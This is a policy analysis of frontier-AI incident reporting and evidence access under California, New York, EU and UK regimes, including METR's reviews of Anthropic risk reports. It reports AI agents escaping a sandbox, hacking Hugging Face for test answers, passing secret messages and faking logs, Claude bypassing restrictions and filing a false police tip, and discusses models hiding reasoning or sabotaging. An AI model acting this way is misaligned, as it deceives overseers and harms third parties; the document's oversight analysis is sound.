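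| Information | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency reports | Everyone | The text, apart from redactions |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| Incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals each year from 2027 |
| Safety employees' reports to the state | Attorney general | Anonymised totals each year from 2027 |

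The confidential documents are exempt from California's public-records law. The attorney general and the emergency office may, but need not, pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. The provision allowing this does not mention the summaries of internal risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing such assessments, because these assessments are among the most likely to matter for national security.

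Only the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not prevent them from reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act, but not to journalists.

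Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give whoever uses it a monthly update on the investigation. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for its protections. The definition excludes contractors and engineers who train models but have no responsibility for critical safety incidents. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects excluded employees who report a violation of SB 53. But that law helps them less when a company does something dangerous but legal, which is quite possible because SB 53 sets no minimum level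 of safety.

### Where New York differs

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended law, like SB 53, uses revenue to decide which developers count as large.

New York allows less time for reporting. A developer has 72 hours from determining that a critical safety incident has occurred to report it, according to the governor's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces. The report contains the same four items as in California, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

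New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. This power may matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office could clarify vague terms as new kinds of incident appear. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the proposed fines.

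Arnold and Llerena find that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Any gap in California's definition therefore also exists in the other two states' laws.

### Must a company report stolen weights?

The incidents that developers must report under SB 53 include unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out), "that results in death or bodily injury". If a spy copies a frontier model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the law does not require the developer to report the theft as an incident.

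The last phrase most naturally applies to all three acts, because it comes after "the model weights", which all three have in common. A lawyer might argue that it applies only to exfiltration, so that unauthorised access would be reportable by itself. That reading is weak, since it would require a company to report a break-in but not a successful theft.

The 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death, but a theft of weights is not a critical safety incident until it has injured someone. Even if terrorists stole the weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to warn anyone before the first injury.

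The weights might be worth more than $1 billion, and the act counts intangible property. But it counts their loss only if a model contributed to it in one of the three listed ways, so theft by a human would not qualify. A model's escape with a copy of its own weights might qualify, if a court accepted that copying something valuable amounts to a loss of property.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a broader definition, which includes thefts of weights that cause property damage. That definition only helps determine which employees the act protects and does not add to what companies have to report.

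A theft might also show that the company had failed to follow its published framework, which would be a violation, but the state would first have to learn of the theft.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The first serious test of the incident definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well AI agents could hack. It was using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, with their safety filters off, in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents used an unknown software flaw to get out, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test answers.

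At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the four categories require injury or enormous damage, so only the fourth could have applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

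Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the attack might meet parts of this definition, but they considered the last part the hardest to satisfy because nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited. They also noted that the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

The public learned more in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. Faking a log looks very much like deceiving whoever monitors it, and a cyberattack by hundreds of unsupervised agents resembles one of the routes to catastrophe that the act describes. These details support a fairly good argument that OpenAI had a duty to report the attack, although a court could still find that the attack did not show a materially higher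 risk of mass harm. The emergency office told Mission Local that the act does not aim to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but leaves open whether this one was.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

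In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Neither state's law probably required a report. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. The tip fell outside the definition of a reportable incident in California's SB 53 because it injured nobody and deceived the police rather than the model's developer. The cases in which Claude got around a restriction come closer, but a model can do that without deception, and Anthropic described their impact as minimal, which does not suggest a greater risk of catastrophe. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below the law's computing threshold, in which case SB 53 would encourage a report but not require one.

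If the tip had qualified, Anthropic would have had to tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But that period starts when the company discovers the incident, and New York's 72-hour period starts no earlier, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that watches its models closely. A company that takes two months to notice an incident can still report it on time.

SB 53 also does not require anyone to tell the victims of an incident, so the police might have learned nothing from Anthropic's report. The public would eventually have seen the incident only as part of an anonymised yearly total. Anthropic's voluntary disclosure was far more informative than anything the act would have made public.

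### The federal early-warning system

The Super Intelligence Force, the task force President Trump created in October, plans a system for laboratories to warn the federal government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the force's vice chairs, will build it. The force's first case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, would be unlikely to qualify as an incident under California law.

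| | California | Federal plan |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Four narrow kinds of critical safety incident | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues |
| Who builds or runs the system | Office of Emergency Services | A senior Pentagon official |
| Legal basis | A statute with civil penalties | No new law or rule discussed at the first meeting |

The federal system would cover much more, and officials could learn of a problem before it hurt anyone. The force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". But the warning is not law, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that stayed silent. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

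The public might see even less than in California, which has to publish yearly totals. Company reports could fall under the freedom-of-information exemption for confidential commercial information, and officials might classify some of them. The task force could also publish yearly totals without exposing any individual company.

The federal system could also reduce what the states receive. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent, even if companies then send no reports to the state. The law firm Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York. If California used this power, a developer that chose the federal standard could satisfy the state's incident rule by reporting only to the federal government, so the state should at least ask for copies of those reports.

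### Can Washington override the state laws?

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Congress could override state law, but Mission Local reported after the summer's attacks that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

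SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The contract exception could become important as more laboratories sign agreements with the government. If an agreement forbade a company to disclose a test result, the company might argue that it could omit the result from its California transparency report. It would have to show that the agreement was a contract and that it could not comply with both the agreement and SB 53.

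### What the laws have produced so far

SB 53 has already helped outsiders check a company's conduct against its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the group said the model had reached OpenAI's "high risk" level for cybersecurity, but that the company did not appear to have put in place the required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. Whether or not the allegation is right, the group could make it because the framework was public and OpenAI had a legal duty to follow it.

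The confidential reports have produced far fewer visible results. California has no official count of incidents yet, because its first annual report is not due until 2027. At the August hearing Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Voters are unlikely to be able to tell if the chair of the responsible committee cannot.

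On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and others. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The caption cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

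These are one side's allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also complained that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had found.

The most revealing figure to come out of California so far is the count of more than 80 losses of control, which Bonta's office says it got from OpenAI during an investigation. If none of them met SB 53's definition of an incident, the state's first annual report could accurately list zero incidents.

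### How much should stay confidential?

The legislature made incident reports confidential because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. As with software flaws, this reason weakens once the company has fixed the problem and the remaining risk is mostly to its reputation.

Companies also worry that what they disclose will be used against them. Arnold and Llerena accept that voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than silent ones, and that companies need clear rules to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI's complaint about Bonta's lawsuit partly reflects this worry, although The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has also asked for a stronger SB 53. A mandatory rule would at least treat silent companies as harshly as those that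 report.

Arnold and Llerena want laws to cover stolen weights and losses of control even when nobody is harmed, as well as other events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures. A developer could first send a brief notice, then a full report once it had dealt with the problem. They also want officials to have the power to investigate and to share their findings with legislators and, where appropriate, the public.

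California may move in this direction. On 18 November, Governor Newsom announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

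Wider reporting would not help the public much if the results stayed anonymous. Few companies are large enough to face the full set of duties, and under the present definition most reportable incidents would involve injuries or enormous damage. Journalists would probably have named the company long before the annual report appeared. For less visible incidents, anonymity would protect careless companies as well as careful ones. The state could instead publish a short notice of each incident 90 days after the company fixed the problem, with a deadline for publication in case it never did. The notice would name the company, the type of failure and how long the company took to notice it. Customers could use these notices to choose a supplier.

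## Model evidence in the European Union and Britain

Most leading developers have promised to report stolen model weights to European Union officials within five days, whereas California's law doesn't require a report until someone is hurt. Since August 2026, EU officials have also been able to demand access to the models themselves. Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests only what companies agree to provide, but it publishes much of what it finds under its own name.

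### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those that match or exceed the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this group. According to the European Commission, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model. They must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

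Because these duties are broad, independent experts spent nine months drafting a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, published it in July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

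That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, has each developer set a "security goal" naming the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover a private group of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. This group closely matches the attacker RAND used to define SL3. The chapter does not mention state hackers, though they could fall under the "other expected threat actors" that a developer must also consider.

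The security goal must also cover insiders, whom the chapter defines as people or AI models with access to sensitive resources. Its examples include senior managers and senior researchers, roughly the people whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes as "sophisticated" insiders. If Anthropic gave the AI Office that standard as its security goal, the office would have good grounds to ask for more.

### A full report for officials and a summary for everyone else

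Before selling a model in the EU, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe what would undermine that judgement. It includes all the relevant test results, the security goal and the measures meant to meet it. For each test, the company must supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. An expert can use these to check whether the scores make sense, and the random selection prevents the company from picking the most flattering ones.

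Unlike California, the EU requires that its office receive the report without redactions, except for passages that a national security law obliges the company to remove. That exception has become more important since the United States created its classified test. If the NSA told a developer its model's score, the developer would probably have to leave it out of the report, and European officials might never see the result of the most demanding hacking test the model had taken.

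The AI Office does not approve models in advance. The report is due by the day of release, and a company acting in good faith may send a shorter version that day and the rest up to 15 business days later. A model that a company uses only internally may not need a report, because the duty applies to models placed on the market. The chapter still requires a general description of how more advanced models may differ from the current one, but such a description is a poor substitute for test results.

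Outside evaluators are meant to check the company's work and must not depend on it financially. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most kinds of test. A company may proceed without outside evaluators if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must explain this to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty.

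After release, companies must also give some independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. A company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These findings may be the public's best source of information under the Code, because independent researchers write them. However, the company chooses the researchers under criteria it writes and publishes, and it only has to admit an "adequate number".

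The official public version is much weaker. A signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken its defences. The company is the first to judge what is necessary. Anthropic and other leading developers already publish long reports on their new models, so the summary may not add much.

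### Reporting a theft within five days

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| What the model was involved in | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

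The chapter counts both unauthorised access to weights and copying of them as reportable incidents, even if nobody was hurt. The first report must identify the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. California requires far less detail from developers.

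As in California, the period starts only when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so poor monitoring still delays the deadline. The chapter also has a legal weakness, because it gives the AI Act's definitions priority over its own. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, but does not mention stolen weights. A company could therefore argue that a theft with no further consequences is not a serious incident. The argument is not very convincing, since the chapter explicitly lists theft of weights, but Latham & Watkins agree that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open.

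The attack on Hugging Face, which California's emergency office judged too minor to report, looks like a breach in the five-day category. But the chapter does not require anyone to publish the reports, or even yearly totals, so Europeans might not learn whether OpenAI had sent an incident report.

### What officials may do with the evidence

Article 78 of the AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. The EU's treaties also forbid them to reveal professional secrets, even after they leave their jobs. Anyone may request EU documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. American law has no such balancing test for confidential commercial information. But EU courts have often presumed that files from Commission investigations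 should stay closed.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European intelligence agency had its own version of a frontier model, the AI Office could not use the Act to examine how the agency used it.

Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents about commercial models, test them, order their developers to reduce risks and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a violation. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

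*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these powers work. Officials can request as much access as the developer's employees have, including to the weights and source code. They can also require the company to switch off logging that would record what they asked the model. This addresses the NNSA's problem of how to put secret questions to a private company's model, although officials using the company's servers would still have to trust that it had stopped recording.

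The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, and has to consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. In urgent cases it can temporarily keep a model off the market if there appears to be a violation of the Act and a risk of serious damage. This power resembles Howard Lutnick's order against Anthropic, but the Commission has to find a likely violation first, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

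Before fining a developer, the European Commission must show it the evidence, some of which may be another company's secrets. To protect those secrets, the Commission lets a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the unredacted file on the developer's behalf. They may not pass the contents to the developer, and they must tell the Commission if they go to work for the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

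CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, objected to the draft of this rule in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation* (2026). It called the access too broad and feared it would expose confidential information about models. The final regulation still allows unredacted access, but the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases if disclosure would do more harm than good. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a company should not have to defend itself against evidence that nobody on its side has read. But it does not help the public, because only advisers to the accused company may join the group.

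### Patient supervision, or none?

The powers have had little visible effect so far. The European Commission says its first choice is private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it holds the formal powers in reserve. There appears to have been no public enforcement case against a frontier developer in the first four months.

In a private dialogue, engineers may admit a problem that their lawyers would keep out of a formal reply, and the threat of a fine gives the company a reason to fix it. But outsiders cannot tell whether an office is getting results or doing very little. The Commission could publish the number of dialogues it has held and the types of problem developers corrected, without naming anyone.

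The office may also have too few staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have the heaviest duties, a number that a small team might manage. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

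### How the EU waited for Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations, most of them American, access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that the Commission had tried for weeks to get access and failed. OpenAI was sharing its own hacking model with the AI Office. At the end of May, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

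Anthropic invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to use Claude Mythos. But on 1 July, after the US export controls, the Commission confirmed that ENISA did not yet have access, as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported. ENISA began testing the later Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

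The AI Act's enforcement powers did not exist until August, so this was not a failure of those powers. Even now, they might not cover a similar case, because a preview that no European customer can use may not count as being on the EU market, and ENISA cannot use the AI Office's powers. The Act gives European officials the strongest claim to evidence about models that Europeans can buy, but officials may most need to test a model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell.

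### How the British institute works

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview by mid-April. The government set up the institute in 2023, and it is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. The institute has no power to demand a model, fine a company or stop a release.

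The EU chapter's drafters cited the institute as an example of how to hire. It recruited specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and paid them far more than civil servants usually earn. The institute therefore has staff who understand the models, though some may expect to return to the companies whose models they are testing.

The institute is also close to the intelligence community. Its staff normally need security clearance, and the director of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the taskforce it grew out of. GCHQ's cybersecurity arm, the NCSC, advises on its hacking tests, so testers can draw on knowledge of real attacks that no university has. But British freedom-of-information law gives almost absolute protection to anything GCHQ supplies, so outsiders would struggle to obtain the parts of a test that came from the NCSC. Still, a science department runs the institute, whereas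 in the United States the director of a code-breaking agency has the final say over the classified test.

The AI Security Institute has published more about individual companies over time. In May 2024 it identified the models it had tested only by colours such as Red and Purple, according to a copy of its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. Readers could compare the models but could not hold any company responsible for a bad result. The institute now names the models. The US centre used to publish its own reports but stopped in June 2026.

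### What Britain published about Mythos

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, called "capture the flag", a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires many steps in the right order. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps per attempt and was the first model to finish all 32. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The testers limited each attempt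 to 100 million tokens and expected that a higher limit would have produced better results.

Mythos Preview could not complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial equipment. A newer version completed it in May (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). On 1 December the AI Security Institute published results from a harder network, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

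| Published in 2026 | Model | Network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

After three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, although the newer version's success on Cooling Tower suggests that it had improved. The December result is much firmer. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 75%, it would have at most about a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

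The simulated networks in the institute's Mythos tests had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but they could not say whether it would succeed against strong defences. Zero Energy partly addresses this question, because it has stronger security controls and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

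The December tests were run with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off, so they do not show what an ordinary customer could do. They are more relevant to the theft of a model, because someone who stole the weights could also remove the safeguards.

### What the evaluation left out

The institute published its scores and methods but not the attacks, which is roughly the division secrecy requires between conclusions and dangerous details. Its work shows that a government tester can publish useful results about a dangerous model within days or weeks. Anthropic had already announced that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, which weakens any objection from a company that a high score advertises its model to criminals. The institute's figures helped network owners judge how seriously to take Anthropic's claim.

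Some of the omissions are harder to justify. The evaluation does not describe the terms on which Anthropic provided the model, or whether the company could comment on a draft or ask for changes. It covers only hacking, so readers do not learn whether the institute also tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had already acted on its findings, but the evaluation does not explain what the institute did.

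Outsiders also find small inconsistencies difficult to resolve. A later report on GPT-5.5 put Mythos Preview's success rate on the hardest exercises at 68.6%, according to Digital Today, rather than the original 73%. A different set of exercises may explain the gap, but only someone with the full records could check.

The AI Security Institute's publications suggest that it has not softened its findings much, though its dependence on companies might tempt it to. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has also published an incident report about agents misbehaving during its own tests. But readers do not know which results it has kept back.

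### When companies stop sharing

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the British testers before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic did not explain the decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In August, the institute had caught Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions. Nothing shows that the two events were connected, but a tester that relies on developers' consent always has to worry that its findings could lead them to withhold models.

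Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US officials had checked them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 12 October, Narayan announced that Britain would keep its early access. When pressed on whether this would last, the minister said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

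Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The government replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release the week before. The quick return of access in October partly supports the government's position, but it came from diplomacy, and the companies could withdraw again without breaking any law.

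### Could each side copy the other?

| | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Why companies share evidence | The law requires it | They agree to |
| What officials can see | An unredacted report, and the model on demand | The model, on agreed terms |
| When they see it | Usually by release | Often before release |
| What the public reads | The company's summary | The institute's own findings |
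| If a company refuses | A fine or a ban | Bad publicity |

The EU could adopt the best part of the British system without a new law. Article 78 protects business secrets, but it does not stop the AI Office from publishing its own conclusion about a model. A one-page notice could state which risks the office examined, whether outside evaluators took part and whether the office accepted the company's reasoning. A company might claim that an unflattering conclusion is a trade secret, and the office should hear that claim before publishing but should not have to accept it.

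Companies might be less frank with the office if they expected it to publish its conclusions. This danger is greater in Britain, where a company can stop sharing information. In the EU, a developer that withholds information risks a fine, so the Commission could publish more than the British institute does without the same risk, though at present it publishes less.

Britain would need legislation to adopt the EU's right to demand evidence. A law could require developers to submit their most capable models before selling them in Britain, and leave the institute free to publish as it does now. The main risk is that companies would release their models later in Britain, or not at all, because the British market is much smaller than the EU's. The institute might also lose some of the informal help that companies give a research partner but not a regulator.

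Neither change would solve the problem that most frontier models are American. Washington could issue another order like the one Lutnick issued in June. If the Commission then used its new powers to demand the restricted model's weights, the developer would have to risk either a fine in Brussels or prosecution in the United States. Testing the model on the developer's own servers would not avoid the conflict if the order covered foreign users, as Lutnick's did.

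## Independent review of companies' confidential evidence

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, but it had let METR, an American non-profit, assess the model. Neither organisation has legal power over Anthropic. Since 2025, however, METR has read internal Anthropic documents that the public will not see and has published its opinion of them. Such a review can partly replace publication if the reviewer sees enough, is free to disagree and can tell readers what the company took out.

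### METR's first review of a risk report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage the company or its customers with catastrophic results. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic treated the report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

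METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how, on 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the full report, with the passages it planned to remove and the text that would replace them. The team also read Anthropic's internal review, samples from earlier tests, and the evidence behind the company's decision that Opus 4 had not reached a higher danger threshold. It then questioned Anthropic's staff in writing and on calls. Both documents went through several revisions before Anthropic published the redacted report and METR published its review.

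Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR looked at what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the balance with the public interest was reasonable, and whether any removed passage affected a point on which it and Anthropic disagreed. It found that the redactions were small and, on balance, justified. Most removed information that competitors could use about how Anthropic filters data and trains its models. METR also confirmed that the public version marks each redaction where it occurs, so readers know that nothing is missing elsewhere. California's SB 53 does not assign anyone to review redactions in this way.

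METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it listed three significant and nine minor problems with Anthropic's argument, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft of its review. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might have learned never to write about bad aims, which would not require a complicated plan, and that it might recognise a test without mentioning it. METR still thought serious sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason that gets weaker with each new model.

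The review also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. METR had asked how far training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If developers penalise bad intentions in this reasoning, the model may simply stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had only read the report would probably have missed the mistake.

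METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. To catch misrepresentations, it wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but it had done only one interview when it published. That employee's account broadly matched the answers, though one interview is weak evidence about a company of that size. The answers remain confidential.

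Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer. METR's review does not mention payment. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could check the text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes.

### More access and more redactions

METR has worked with Anthropic repeatedly since then, on very different terms. For a review in March 2026, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement that allowed Anthropic to edit the summary, though METR approved the final wording. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report, and Anthropic could have vetoed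 their review.

| Published | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, written answers, calls with staff | Check before publication | Changed nothing |
| September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and the model itself for ten working days | Review and edit | Not stated |
| 20 October 2026 | Full report only | Veto and redaction | Suggested minor changes, redacted nothing |
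| 5 November 2026 | Full report and extensive internal data | Redaction | Removed most of the most informative evidence |

METR's deepest work was in November, when it examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It used what it learned to review the matching section of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is useful because a company has an obvious incentive to conclude that it hasn't crossed its own threshold.

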